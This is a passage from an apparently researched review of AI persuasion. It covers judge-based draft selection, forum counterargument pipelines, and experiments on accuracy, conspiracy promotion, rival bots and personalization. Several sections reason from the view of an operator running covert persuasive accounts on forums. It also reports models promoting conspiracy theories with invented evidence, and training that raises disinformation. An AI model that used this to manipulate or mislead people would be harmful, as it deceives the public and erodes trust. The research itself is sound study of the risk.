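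The course of the conversation also mattered. In threads with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. Some back-and-forth was associated with success, but a challenger still arguing after five rounds had almost no chance. When Tan and colleagues compared branches of a thread with equal numbers of replies, those with one challenger did better than those with several. Sending more accounts to press the same point may therefore achieve little, though the result may also reflect stubborn posters attracting more challengers. *Change My View?* uses the conversation up to a random turn to forecast whether a delta will follow.

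The problem is still hard for much newer models. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of winning and losing replies from the data of Tan and colleagues, asking whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their agreement with the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, and GPT-5.5 did best. Some of the errors are surely noise, because a poster may never have read the losing reply. But the models also made consistent mistakes. They preferred replies that stayed close to the post, although people were more likely to give a delta to a reply with new content. They also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

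Every poster in that comparison had been persuaded by at least one reply, so it tested whether models can recognize a persuasive reply, not whether they can tell which posters are open to persuasion. The clearest result on the second ability is still the AUC of 0.54 from 2016, which a current model might well beat. An operator could also add guesses about the poster's age or politics, as the Zurich team did.

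### Persuading without understanding

It seems odd that models persuade so well when they are such poor judges of persuasion. De Wynter and Yuan studied this gap in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), using 38 debates between a person and a model and 13 between two models. In 28 of the debates, GPT-4 Turbo argued under formal rules about when a speaker must answer, justify or withdraw a statement, and 11% of its human opponents said afterward that they had changed their minds.

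Listeners shifted their positions more. The researchers turned the transcripts into audio and played them to 15 people. Those who didn't know AI was involved reported changing position 62% of the time, compared with about 35% for those who knew. Each group had five people, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

Five professional annotators and four models then judged whether each speaker in the same transcripts gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and how strong the arguments were. The annotators agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.86), but the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.0 to 0.6. The models often found no reasons where the annotators had found some. They were also inconsistent. On average, a model chose the debater whose arguments it scored higher as the winner only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

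De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models do not understand the debates and that persuasion may not require understanding. The experiment doesn't quite establish this. They used different models for arguing and grading to avoid favoritism, so no single model both persuaded people and failed the test. Filling in a scoring sheet is also a separate skill, and many good debaters might do it badly. Even the professional annotators agreed much less about who had won, with a kappa of 0.41. The models are also old by now.

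On r/changemyview, the Zurich system won deltas with models from 2024, while GPT-5.5, a much later model, could barely tell which replies had earned them. Evidently, a model can write persuasive replies without being able to explain or predict their success. An operator could therefore get convincing text from a model that reads the thread badly, but would still need accurate stance labels to avoid arguing with allies and to check whether the balance of opinion in the thread had shifted.

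## Writing and selecting a counterargument

Once the software has mapped the thread, it can choose a claim to answer, retrieve evidence, plan an argument, draft several replies, rank them and check the top-ranked one. A current language model could write a reply in one pass, but separate steps let developers control what the reply argues and compare alternatives before posting one.

### From a claim to a set of drafts

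Suppose a commenter writes, "We should close Mill Street because it had eleven crashes last year." The software might choose to counter this argument because many comments repeat it, or because much of the case for closure depends on it.

It then searches for facts. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* describes an elaborate version of this step in DeepDebater, software built for American policy debate, a school and college contest that relies heavily on quoted evidence. DeepDebater searches more than three million "cards" by keyword, often going through hundreds for one argument. Each card holds a passage from a published source, a citation, and a short statement of what the passage supports. This library is better suited to debates about national policy than to the one about Mill Street, where the only relevant evidence may be a council report.

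Next comes the line of attack. Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024), in *Auditing Counterfire*, list three kinds of counterargument: undermining, undercut and rebuttal. Applied to the supporter's comment, with invented facts, they might look like this:

| Line of attack | Reply |
|---|---|
| Deny a premise (undermining) | "The police recorded four crashes on Mill Street. The other seven were on the ring road." |
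| Break the inference (undercut) | "Eleven is a lot, but those drivers will just cut through School Lane, which is narrower." |
| Offer a competing consideration (rebuttal) | "It might well be safer. But ambulances use Mill Street, and the detour would cost them four minutes." |

Denying the premise weakens the argument most if the police figures support the denial, but it fails once someone looks them up and finds eleven crashes. The School Lane reply accepts the number of crashes and needs evidence only about where drivers would go. The ambulance reply doesn't rebut the crash argument, so it works only on readers who care enough about emergency response to weigh it against street safety.

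*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) presents software that explicitly plans an argument by picking a subtopic and a form of reasoning at each step. For a ban on single-use plastics, for example, it might pick the success of existing bans and argue from an example. The researchers generated thousands of arguments with the software, had judge models compare them in pairs, and found that the choices and their order predicted which arguments would score well. They then used those predictions to pick plans the software had not yet tried. The resulting arguments beat those from randomly chosen plans in 78.7% of comparisons between texts of matched length, though a model was again the judge.

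Planning also makes the drafts more varied. A model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself, which leaves a judge little to choose from. In a creative-writing test, Bamberger and colleagues collected eight answers to each request. About 4.9 of the eight were meaningfully different with planned variation, compared with 3.8 for the best alternative method.

### Picking the best draft

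The simplest way to choose is to have a judge model score every draft and post the one with the highest score. Researchers call this best-of-*n*. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, write the rule as:

*î* = arg max *r̂*(*x*, *yᵢ*), for *i* = 1, …, *n*

Here *x* is the text to answer, *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the drafts, and *r̂* is the judge's score. "Arg max" means the value of *i* that gives the highest score. If three drafts score 6.1, 7.4 and 5.9, then *î* = 2 and the system posts the second draft.

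Judges can also compare drafts in pairs. A knockout like the one in the Zurich experiment needs only *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* drafts, so 16 drafts need 15. Comparing every pair of 16 drafts takes 120 comparisons, but one bad judgment then matters much less. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn such results into a ranking. It gives each draft a strength *θ* and sets the probability that draft *i* beats draft *j* at e^*θᵢ* ÷ (e^*θᵢ* + e^*θⱼ*). A draft whose strength is one unit higher than its rival's should win about 73% of the time.

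All of these methods depend on how well the judge's preferences match the drafts' real effects on opinion. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives a formula for an idealized case in which scores and true effects both follow a bell curve. In percentage points of opinion change, it becomes:

expected gain over a random draft = *ρ* × *σ* × *mₙ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true effects, and *σ* is the standard deviation of those effects. *mₙ* is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of *n* random draws is expected to be: about 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The formula holds because part of a high score is luck, so drafts that score one standard deviation above the mean have true effects that average only *ρ* standard deviations above the mean.

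If the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (an invented figure), the expected gains are:

| Drafts | Perfect judge (*ρ* = 1) | Fair judge (*ρ* = 0.5) | Poor judge (*ρ* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.1 points | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 3.5 points | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.5 | 0.5 |

An operator with a poor judge gains almost nothing by writing 100 drafts instead of 16, and would gain far more by improving the judge. The gain also shrinks as the drafts become less varied (a smaller *σ*). Hackenburg and colleagues used a judge that had learned from measured changes of opinion. Selecting among replies gained them 2.32 points with open models but only 0.63 with leading developers' models, possibly because the latter's replies vary less.

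Real judges usually do worse than the formula predicts. Many give whole-number scores, so several drafts tie for first place and the software picks one arbitrarily.

### When the judge rewards style

The formula also assumes that the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge consistently overrates some feature, such as neat formatting, then adding drafts makes it more likely to pick one that has the feature and little else. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on school mathematics questions, where they could check the answers. As they increased the number of drafts, the share of correct selections rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 drafts. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. To counter this, they subtracted a penalty from the score of any draft that looked unlike the model's typical answers, which kept accuracy on the school questions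 at 81.1% with 512 drafts.

An operator in a forum would have trouble noticing such a decline because a counterargument, unlike a mathematics answer, is not right or wrong. If the judge overrates a draft, that draft is posted in the thread, and nobody learns what the rejected drafts would have achieved.

How closely judge models match human judgments depends on what people are asked. Bamberger and colleagues had 288 participants choose the more persuasive argument in pairs about the plastics ban. Their judge model agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 56% of the time. That is a good result for the judge, but it covers only 50 pairs on one topic. *Debatable Intelligence* compared 23 models with human raters on 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people. Many of the larger models ranked the speeches much as the average rater did, but gave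 lower scores. The lower scores would not matter for selecting a counterargument, which depends only on the ranking.

These participants rated arguments, but nobody measured whether the arguments changed their minds. Deltas on r/changemyview are a closer measure of that, and the models did badly on them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found that confident wording helped a reply persuade a poster but had no reliable effect on the models' verdicts. Words such as "we" and "our" made the models less likely to rate a reply as persuasive but had no clear effect on posters. Adding more models as judges may not help much, because the models' verdicts matched one another considerably more than any model's verdicts matched people's.

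The kind of error the judge made also depended on its instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted a reply that had failed in 37.6% of its verdicts. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, that figure fell to 8.6%, but wrong rejections rose from 8.0% to 38.2%. A judge that accepts or rejects nearly everything gives most drafts the same verdict.

AI debaters that readers find persuasive don't necessarily win debates. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates on British politics between 13 computer science students and nine AI debaters. These were three models, each in a plain version, a version in which one component proposed sentences and another selected the most persuasive, and a version that added retrieval. Crowd workers who compared short excerpts ranked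 all nine AI debaters above all 13 students. The software also declared a formal winner whenever a speaker conceded the opponent's main claim or withdrew their own. The AI debaters ranked much lower on formal wins, and selection and retrieval widened the gap between their rankings for persuasiveness and for wins.

Robinson and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that language models write more fluently than they argue. That is probably part of the explanation, but the formal score also puts the models at a disadvantage, because a speaker who never concedes cannot lose and language models tend to be agreeable.

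### Checking the winner

A reply can score highly and still be false, or even argue for the wrong side. Verma and colleagues found that PaLM 2, an older Google model, supported the opinion it was supposed to oppose in about 10% of cases. A stance detector could catch most of these mistakes, but invented facts are harder to catch. Bamberger and colleagues' software cannot look anything up, so it cannot check whether a claim in its own argument is made up.

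DeepDebater uses a second model to criticize each draft and send it back for more evidence or another revision until the draft passes or the process reaches a set limit. Every substantive claim is supposed to trace back to an evidence card. Five debate coaches rated the system's summaries 4.81 out of 5 for faithfulness to their evidence, compared with 4.05 for human-written summaries. Tracing a claim to its source can show that the source supports it, but the source may still be wrong or one-sided.

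### Who judged the systems

Verma and colleagues gave several models 2,000 posts from r/changemyview, along with passages from news articles and Wikipedia, and asked for replies in different styles, including one that asked the reader questions and one that focused on facts and evidence. This produced 32,000 counterarguments. Crowd workers rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies best among the automatic ones, but a separate group of 1,879 people ranked human replies higher. On a scale where lower is better, fact-based replies averaged 2.19 when written by people and 2.56 when written by the model, and questioning replies averaged 2.24 and 2.93. The models are now several generations old, so the lasting lesson is that readers preferred the human replies even though an automatic quality score had rated the model's fact-based replies highly, at 0.81 out of 1.

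DeepDebater's developers used other AI models to judge its full debates. They ran 20 simulated rounds in which the system faced an opening case that people had written in advance. Gemini awarded the system 85% of the rounds. Given the same transcripts, Claude awarded it 80% and GPT-4.1 83%, although 83% of 20 rounds is not a whole number of wins. The result therefore does not depend on one judge model, but a human audience might have voted differently. The paper's title uses the word "superpersuasive", but the developers did not measure anyone's opinion before and after the debates.

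*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people read each debate and rated both sides without knowing who had written which. The model won 51.2% of the time, and its average performance score placed it 6th of 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on convincingness, evidence or originality. A judge that rewarded presentation would therefore have overstated the model's advantage.

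A rater can vote for the better debater and still disagree with them, so a vote doesn't show that the rater changed their mind. Belluzzo and colleagues also asked raters for their own position before and after the debate. Raters tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether a person or the model had argued it. The direction of influence is unclear, because raters may also have picked the side they had come to agree with.

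### Showing readers the counterarguments openly

The same technique can help people examine an argument. *ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) describes a reading tool that highlights the main claims in a newspaper opinion piece and shows AI-written counterarguments beside them. Readers can also debate with the software and ask for a different argument if they find one unconvincing. They know where the counterarguments come from and have chosen to see them.

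Pitre and Luther tested the tool on 24 people, each of whom read one article without it and then another with it. Afterward they wrote down whatever claims and counterarguments they could think of. They produced more of both after using the tool, and usually added their own details instead of repeating what the software had written. Three expert debaters compared counterarguments from the two conditions. All three agreed on 35 of 48 pairs, and in 71% of those they preferred the counterargument written after using the tool.

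All participants used the tool second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. It is also unsurprising that they could write more counterarguments right after reading several ready-made ones. Pitre and Luther did not test whether the benefit lasted once people went back to reading without the tool.

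## What makes AI arguments more persuasive, and what it does to their accuracy

Choosing the best of several drafts is one way to make AI arguments more persuasive. In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested larger models, further training, different instructions and personalization. In three experiments, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom to adopt assigned positions on 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

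### What each method added

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the persuasive effect of a conversation.

| Method | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 (predicted) |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 7.3 | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Selecting replies with a judge model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
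| Selecting replies with a judge model, leading developers' models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among models from leading developers, however, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger, and 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's post-training probably explains the gap between them. In a direct comparison, that gap was 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

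Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training to make models more persuasive. In the first, they fine-tuned open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no reliable gain. The Zurich team's model, trained on winning Reddit comments, had done worse than the alternatives, so imitating successful arguments may be a weak method.

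Second, they trained their judge model, which they call a reward model, on 56,283 conversations and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. That increase of about half is probably the basis for the researchers' statement that post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%.

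They warn that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on leading models. The concern is real, but the judge was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants that a small operator would have trouble collecting.

The researchers also assigned one of eight instructions at random in each conversation. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, did worse than that basic instruction. So did deep canvassing, which draws out people's views before offering arguments, though it may suit longer conversations better.

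Personalization helped, but no method of it added more than one point.

### A conversation or a single message

A forum reply is closer to a single message than to a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversation moved opinion by 2.94 points more. That would be a gain of 48%, although the researchers report 41%. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and its conversation by 3.60 points more, a gain of 52%. For both models, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversation.

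A single reply may keep more of a conversation's persuasive effect if it addresses the reader's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI then argued against the theory, either in a conversation or in one message tailored to what the person had written. The single message was not substantially less effective than the conversation, and it is closer to what happens on r/changemyview. But participants in both studies had agreed to read what the AI wrote, whereas forum users can scroll past it.

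When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

### The number of claims

According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the main thing these methods have in common is that they increase the number of fact-checkable claims, such as "crashes fell by a third during the trial" rather than "the trial was a disgrace". When instructed to use evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

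Instructions that produced more claims also tended to change opinions more, with a correlation of 0.77. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of opinion change. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and 75% among leading developers' models. Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with expert humans and found that the number of claims also predicted how persuasive the humans were.

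These figures are weaker evidence for this mechanism than they appear. The correlation comes from only eight instructions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, and telling a model to use evidence may also make it sound more confident or keep it on the subject. With open models, the judge model's selection added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the judge was probably selecting mostly for something else.

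To test the role of facts, Costello and colleagues told an AI to argue against conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoning. In two experiments with 2,193 people, this was the only change that substantially weakened the AI's case. The AI was not substantially less persuasive when people knew it would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, or when its replies were half as long. The shorter replies presumably contained fewer claims, which counts somewhat against the idea that more claims make an argument more persuasive. However, the researchers planned their group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller loss.

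In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to repeat the result on instructions directly and got a different one. They used Hackenburg and colleagues' information instruction in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the American minimum wage and on college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Across all seven models, the instruction worked no better than a plain request to persuade. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, but it made GPT-5 less persuasive. GPT-5 increased the share of people on its side by 20.4 percentage points with the plain request, but by only 11.0 with the information instruction.

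Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Heavier use of sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with larger changes, and challenging or rebutting the person with smaller ones. A model probably rebuts more when the person it is talking to resists, so the smaller changes may not mean that counterarguments are less persuasive.

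These results are compatible if arguments need relevant facts but do not keep improving as a model adds more. A recent model may include enough evidence without being told to, and asking it for more could leave less room for other things that persuade people. Chen and colleagues also caution that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at the whole task, so experiments that remove facts could overstate their importance.

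### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, then used a version with web search to rate each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). They counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81% met that threshold. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

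The methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor. Selection by the judge model lowered open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but had no reliable effect on persuasiveness.

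To estimate what an operator could achieve by combining the methods, the researchers used a statistical model to identify the conditions likely to be most persuasive, then measured the effect in 500 conversations from them:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on those who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
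| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

These figures imply about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. The number of accurate claims also rose, from about five to 16, so a reader would see the errors mixed in with plenty of accurate information.

The errors look more like a side effect of producing many claims than a source of persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. An operator who cares only about persuasion still has little reason to remove the errors, and training a judge on changes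 of opinion does not directly teach it to reject them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If false claims work about as well as true ones, an AI might argue for a false conclusion as effectively as for a true one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a model that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model rated about nine in ten of these theories false.

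In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. In the second experiment, the ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the two directions was not statistically significant in either experiment, so truth had no clear advantage on average. The ordinary model's safeguards also made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to.

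Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often than arguing against it. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. But participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they learned more from them.

Costello and colleagues then told the people they had misled that the AI might have lied, and had a second model correct its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. This shows that the new beliefs could be readily corrected under ideal conditions. The correction came immediately, and the second model had the full transcript and the first model's instructions. Someone misled by a covert account would rarely have any of these advantages.

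In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate, truthful arguments. Its arguments against the theories remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts.

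When it complied, even the accurate version still raised belief, mostly by presenting true but suggestive facts without their context, a way of misleading people that researchers call paltering. For example, someone could promote the theory that the moon landing was faked by dwelling on the real loss of original NASA tapes without mentioning the surviving copies. Checking each claim separately would not catch this, and neither would the accuracy scores in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

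The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and, again, permission to invent evidence:

| Model | Belief change when told to promote | Belief change when told to debunk | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not given separately | 3.6% |

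GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations. It openly refused in 15.6% and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people believed the theory less afterward. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time. Among them, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. This fits the idea that false claims are not what makes the arguments persuasive, though the models differ in many other ways.

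Before and after these conversations, participants also wrote a social media post about the theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. Truth had a clear advantage in what they were willing to post. After participants heard the case against a theory, the share who would probably post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok promoted a theory, the share willing to post in its favor rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

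People may be more careful about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If real posting follows the same pattern, a campaign for a false theory could persuade people privately but gain little public support from them. However, nobody published these posts, and an operator could use its own accounts to post the missing support.

### When both sides use such systems

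Opposing campaigns can both use persuasive AI. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that argued from different political values each moved people towards their own side, although some people with more extreme views may have become more entrenched. Two equally persuasive systems would cancel each other out if their effects added up, but nobody knows whether this happens, because no published experiment appears to have had rival AI systems compete to change the same people's political opinions.

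In the closest test, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked 68 people to judge whether statements about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Accuracy went from 63.2% to 70.1% when participants heard both sides, and from 61.4% to 60.0% when they heard one.

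An opponent helps because a lone adviser can talk many people out of a correct belief. In the sessions with one adviser, about half of the participants who started with the right answer ended up wrong when the adviser argued for the wrong one. Advisers who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, even without an opponent, and about three-quarters of the participants who heard them after starting wrong ended up right.

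Rahman and colleagues gave both debaters the same model, access to sources and an equal number of turns. A forum guarantees none of these. One side may post more often, and a reader may see only one side. The sides may also differ in accuracy. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes an experiment in which models with the same instructions made more false statements when they argued for right-wing candidates. A dispute over whether safer streets justify longer journeys also has no correct answer for debate to reveal.

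Costello and colleagues suggest that debunking may win when opposing bots compete, because it had the larger effect on what people would post. They did not test this, and the suggestion applies only when one side is defending a falsehood.

Competition could also reward worse behavior. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, on messages that a simulated audience preferred, while instructing them to remain truthful. After one form of this training, Llama won about 55% of election contests against its untrained version, and the share of its campaign messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. In social media posts, the share rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for Llama. Other language models played the voters and social media users, so the results show how training for approval can affect a model's honesty,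 but not how a human audience would respond.

It is also unclear whether rival campaigns would push people further apart. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a mathematical model of two competing elites for whom AI has made persuasion easy. Both benefit from a society near an even split, where a small shift of opinion changes the majority. But each also has a reason to move opinion to a position that its rival would find hard to reverse. Depending on which incentive is stronger, competition in the model can increase or reduce polarization.

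## Tailoring arguments to the reader

Personal data barely improved the AI's results in the Zurich experiment or the 2025 *Science* study, but a well-known debate experiment seemed to show a large benefit. "Tailoring" covers three practices that need different information, and separating them makes the disagreement easier to follow.

### Three kinds of tailoring

A system can answer the reasons a person gave, fit its argument to group traits such as age or party, or fit it to the person's inferred personality or values. Suppose someone in the Mill Street thread writes, "Close it. There were eleven crashes last year, and my son walks to school that way." With invented facts, the replies might be:

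| Tailored to | What the system relies on | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | The crashes and the walk to school | "Nearly all of those crashes happened after dark. At school time, your son would be safer with a crossing guard than with all that traffic on School Lane." |
| Group traits | A guess that the commenter is conservative | "The council shouldn't spend our taxes on telling people where they can drive." |
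| Personality | A guess that the commenter is careful and likes order | "There's still no plan for buses or deliveries. Closing the street first and sorting out the details later is asking for trouble." |

Only the reply to the stated reasons deals with the crashes, and it needs no information beyond the comment. The categories can overlap. For example, the remark about the son is part of the argument but also reveals that the commenter is a parent.

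Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* gives real examples of the first two. A woman who was certain that the September 11 attacks were an inside job cited the collapse of Building 7, President Bush's calm reaction and the temperature of burning jet fuel. An AI answered each point, and her confidence fell from 100% to 40%. In another experiment, GPT-4 argued for a basic income by emphasizing economic growth to a white Republican man and economic justice to a Black Democratic woman.

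### The debate experiment

The basic income debates come from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 Americans for 600 short debates, each against GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers also sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 12 conditions of 50 debates each.

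The researchers assigned sides at random, so many people defended a view they didn't hold. Participants had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Before and after the debate, they rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5.

The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
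|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the result for GPT-4 with personal data is clearly distinguishable from chance.

An 81.2% rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the number of people who changed their minds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If 30% of people agree with their opponent's side after debating a human, the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives 0.78, which corresponds to a probability of 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

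Salvi and colleagues also report a 64.4% chance that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human, leaving out ties. This restates the same result, since 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of its opponents. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data had an average advantage over a human of 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Part of that advantage arose because people who debated the other kinds of opponent tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend.

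Neither figure isolates the effect of personal data, because the comparison replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the data at the same time. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data gives 1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487, or a 48.7% rise in the odds.

The original paper reported that difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and urged caution about crediting the advantage to personalization alone. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a slight reduction in the odds to more than a doubling.

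### Studies that found little or no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested single messages on 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each message, which was about 200 words long and addressed one of four political issues. Some people read a generic message, some read one tailored to between one and nine of their traits, and some read one tailored to traits they didn't have. Compared with a control group, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12.

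The overall gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance, but on sanctions against China the tailored messages were clearly weaker, at 7.29 points compared with 11.94 for the generic ones. Giving GPT-4 more traits didn't reliably help. Teeny and Matz objected that this did not rule out a benefit from AI personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said they expected other experiments to find one.

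*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on schools. The persuasive messages and conversations generally moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and tailored messages did no better than generic ones. The experiments could detect a difference of about 1.5 points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

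The evidence from 2026 is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested short charity appeals tailored to readers' age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants could donate from a ten-cent bonus. Tailoring made no reliable difference among the 658 participants in the first experiment. Among the 642 in the second, people gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus after tailored appeals and 11.1% after generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 appeals, so better tailoring by the model cannot explain the different results.

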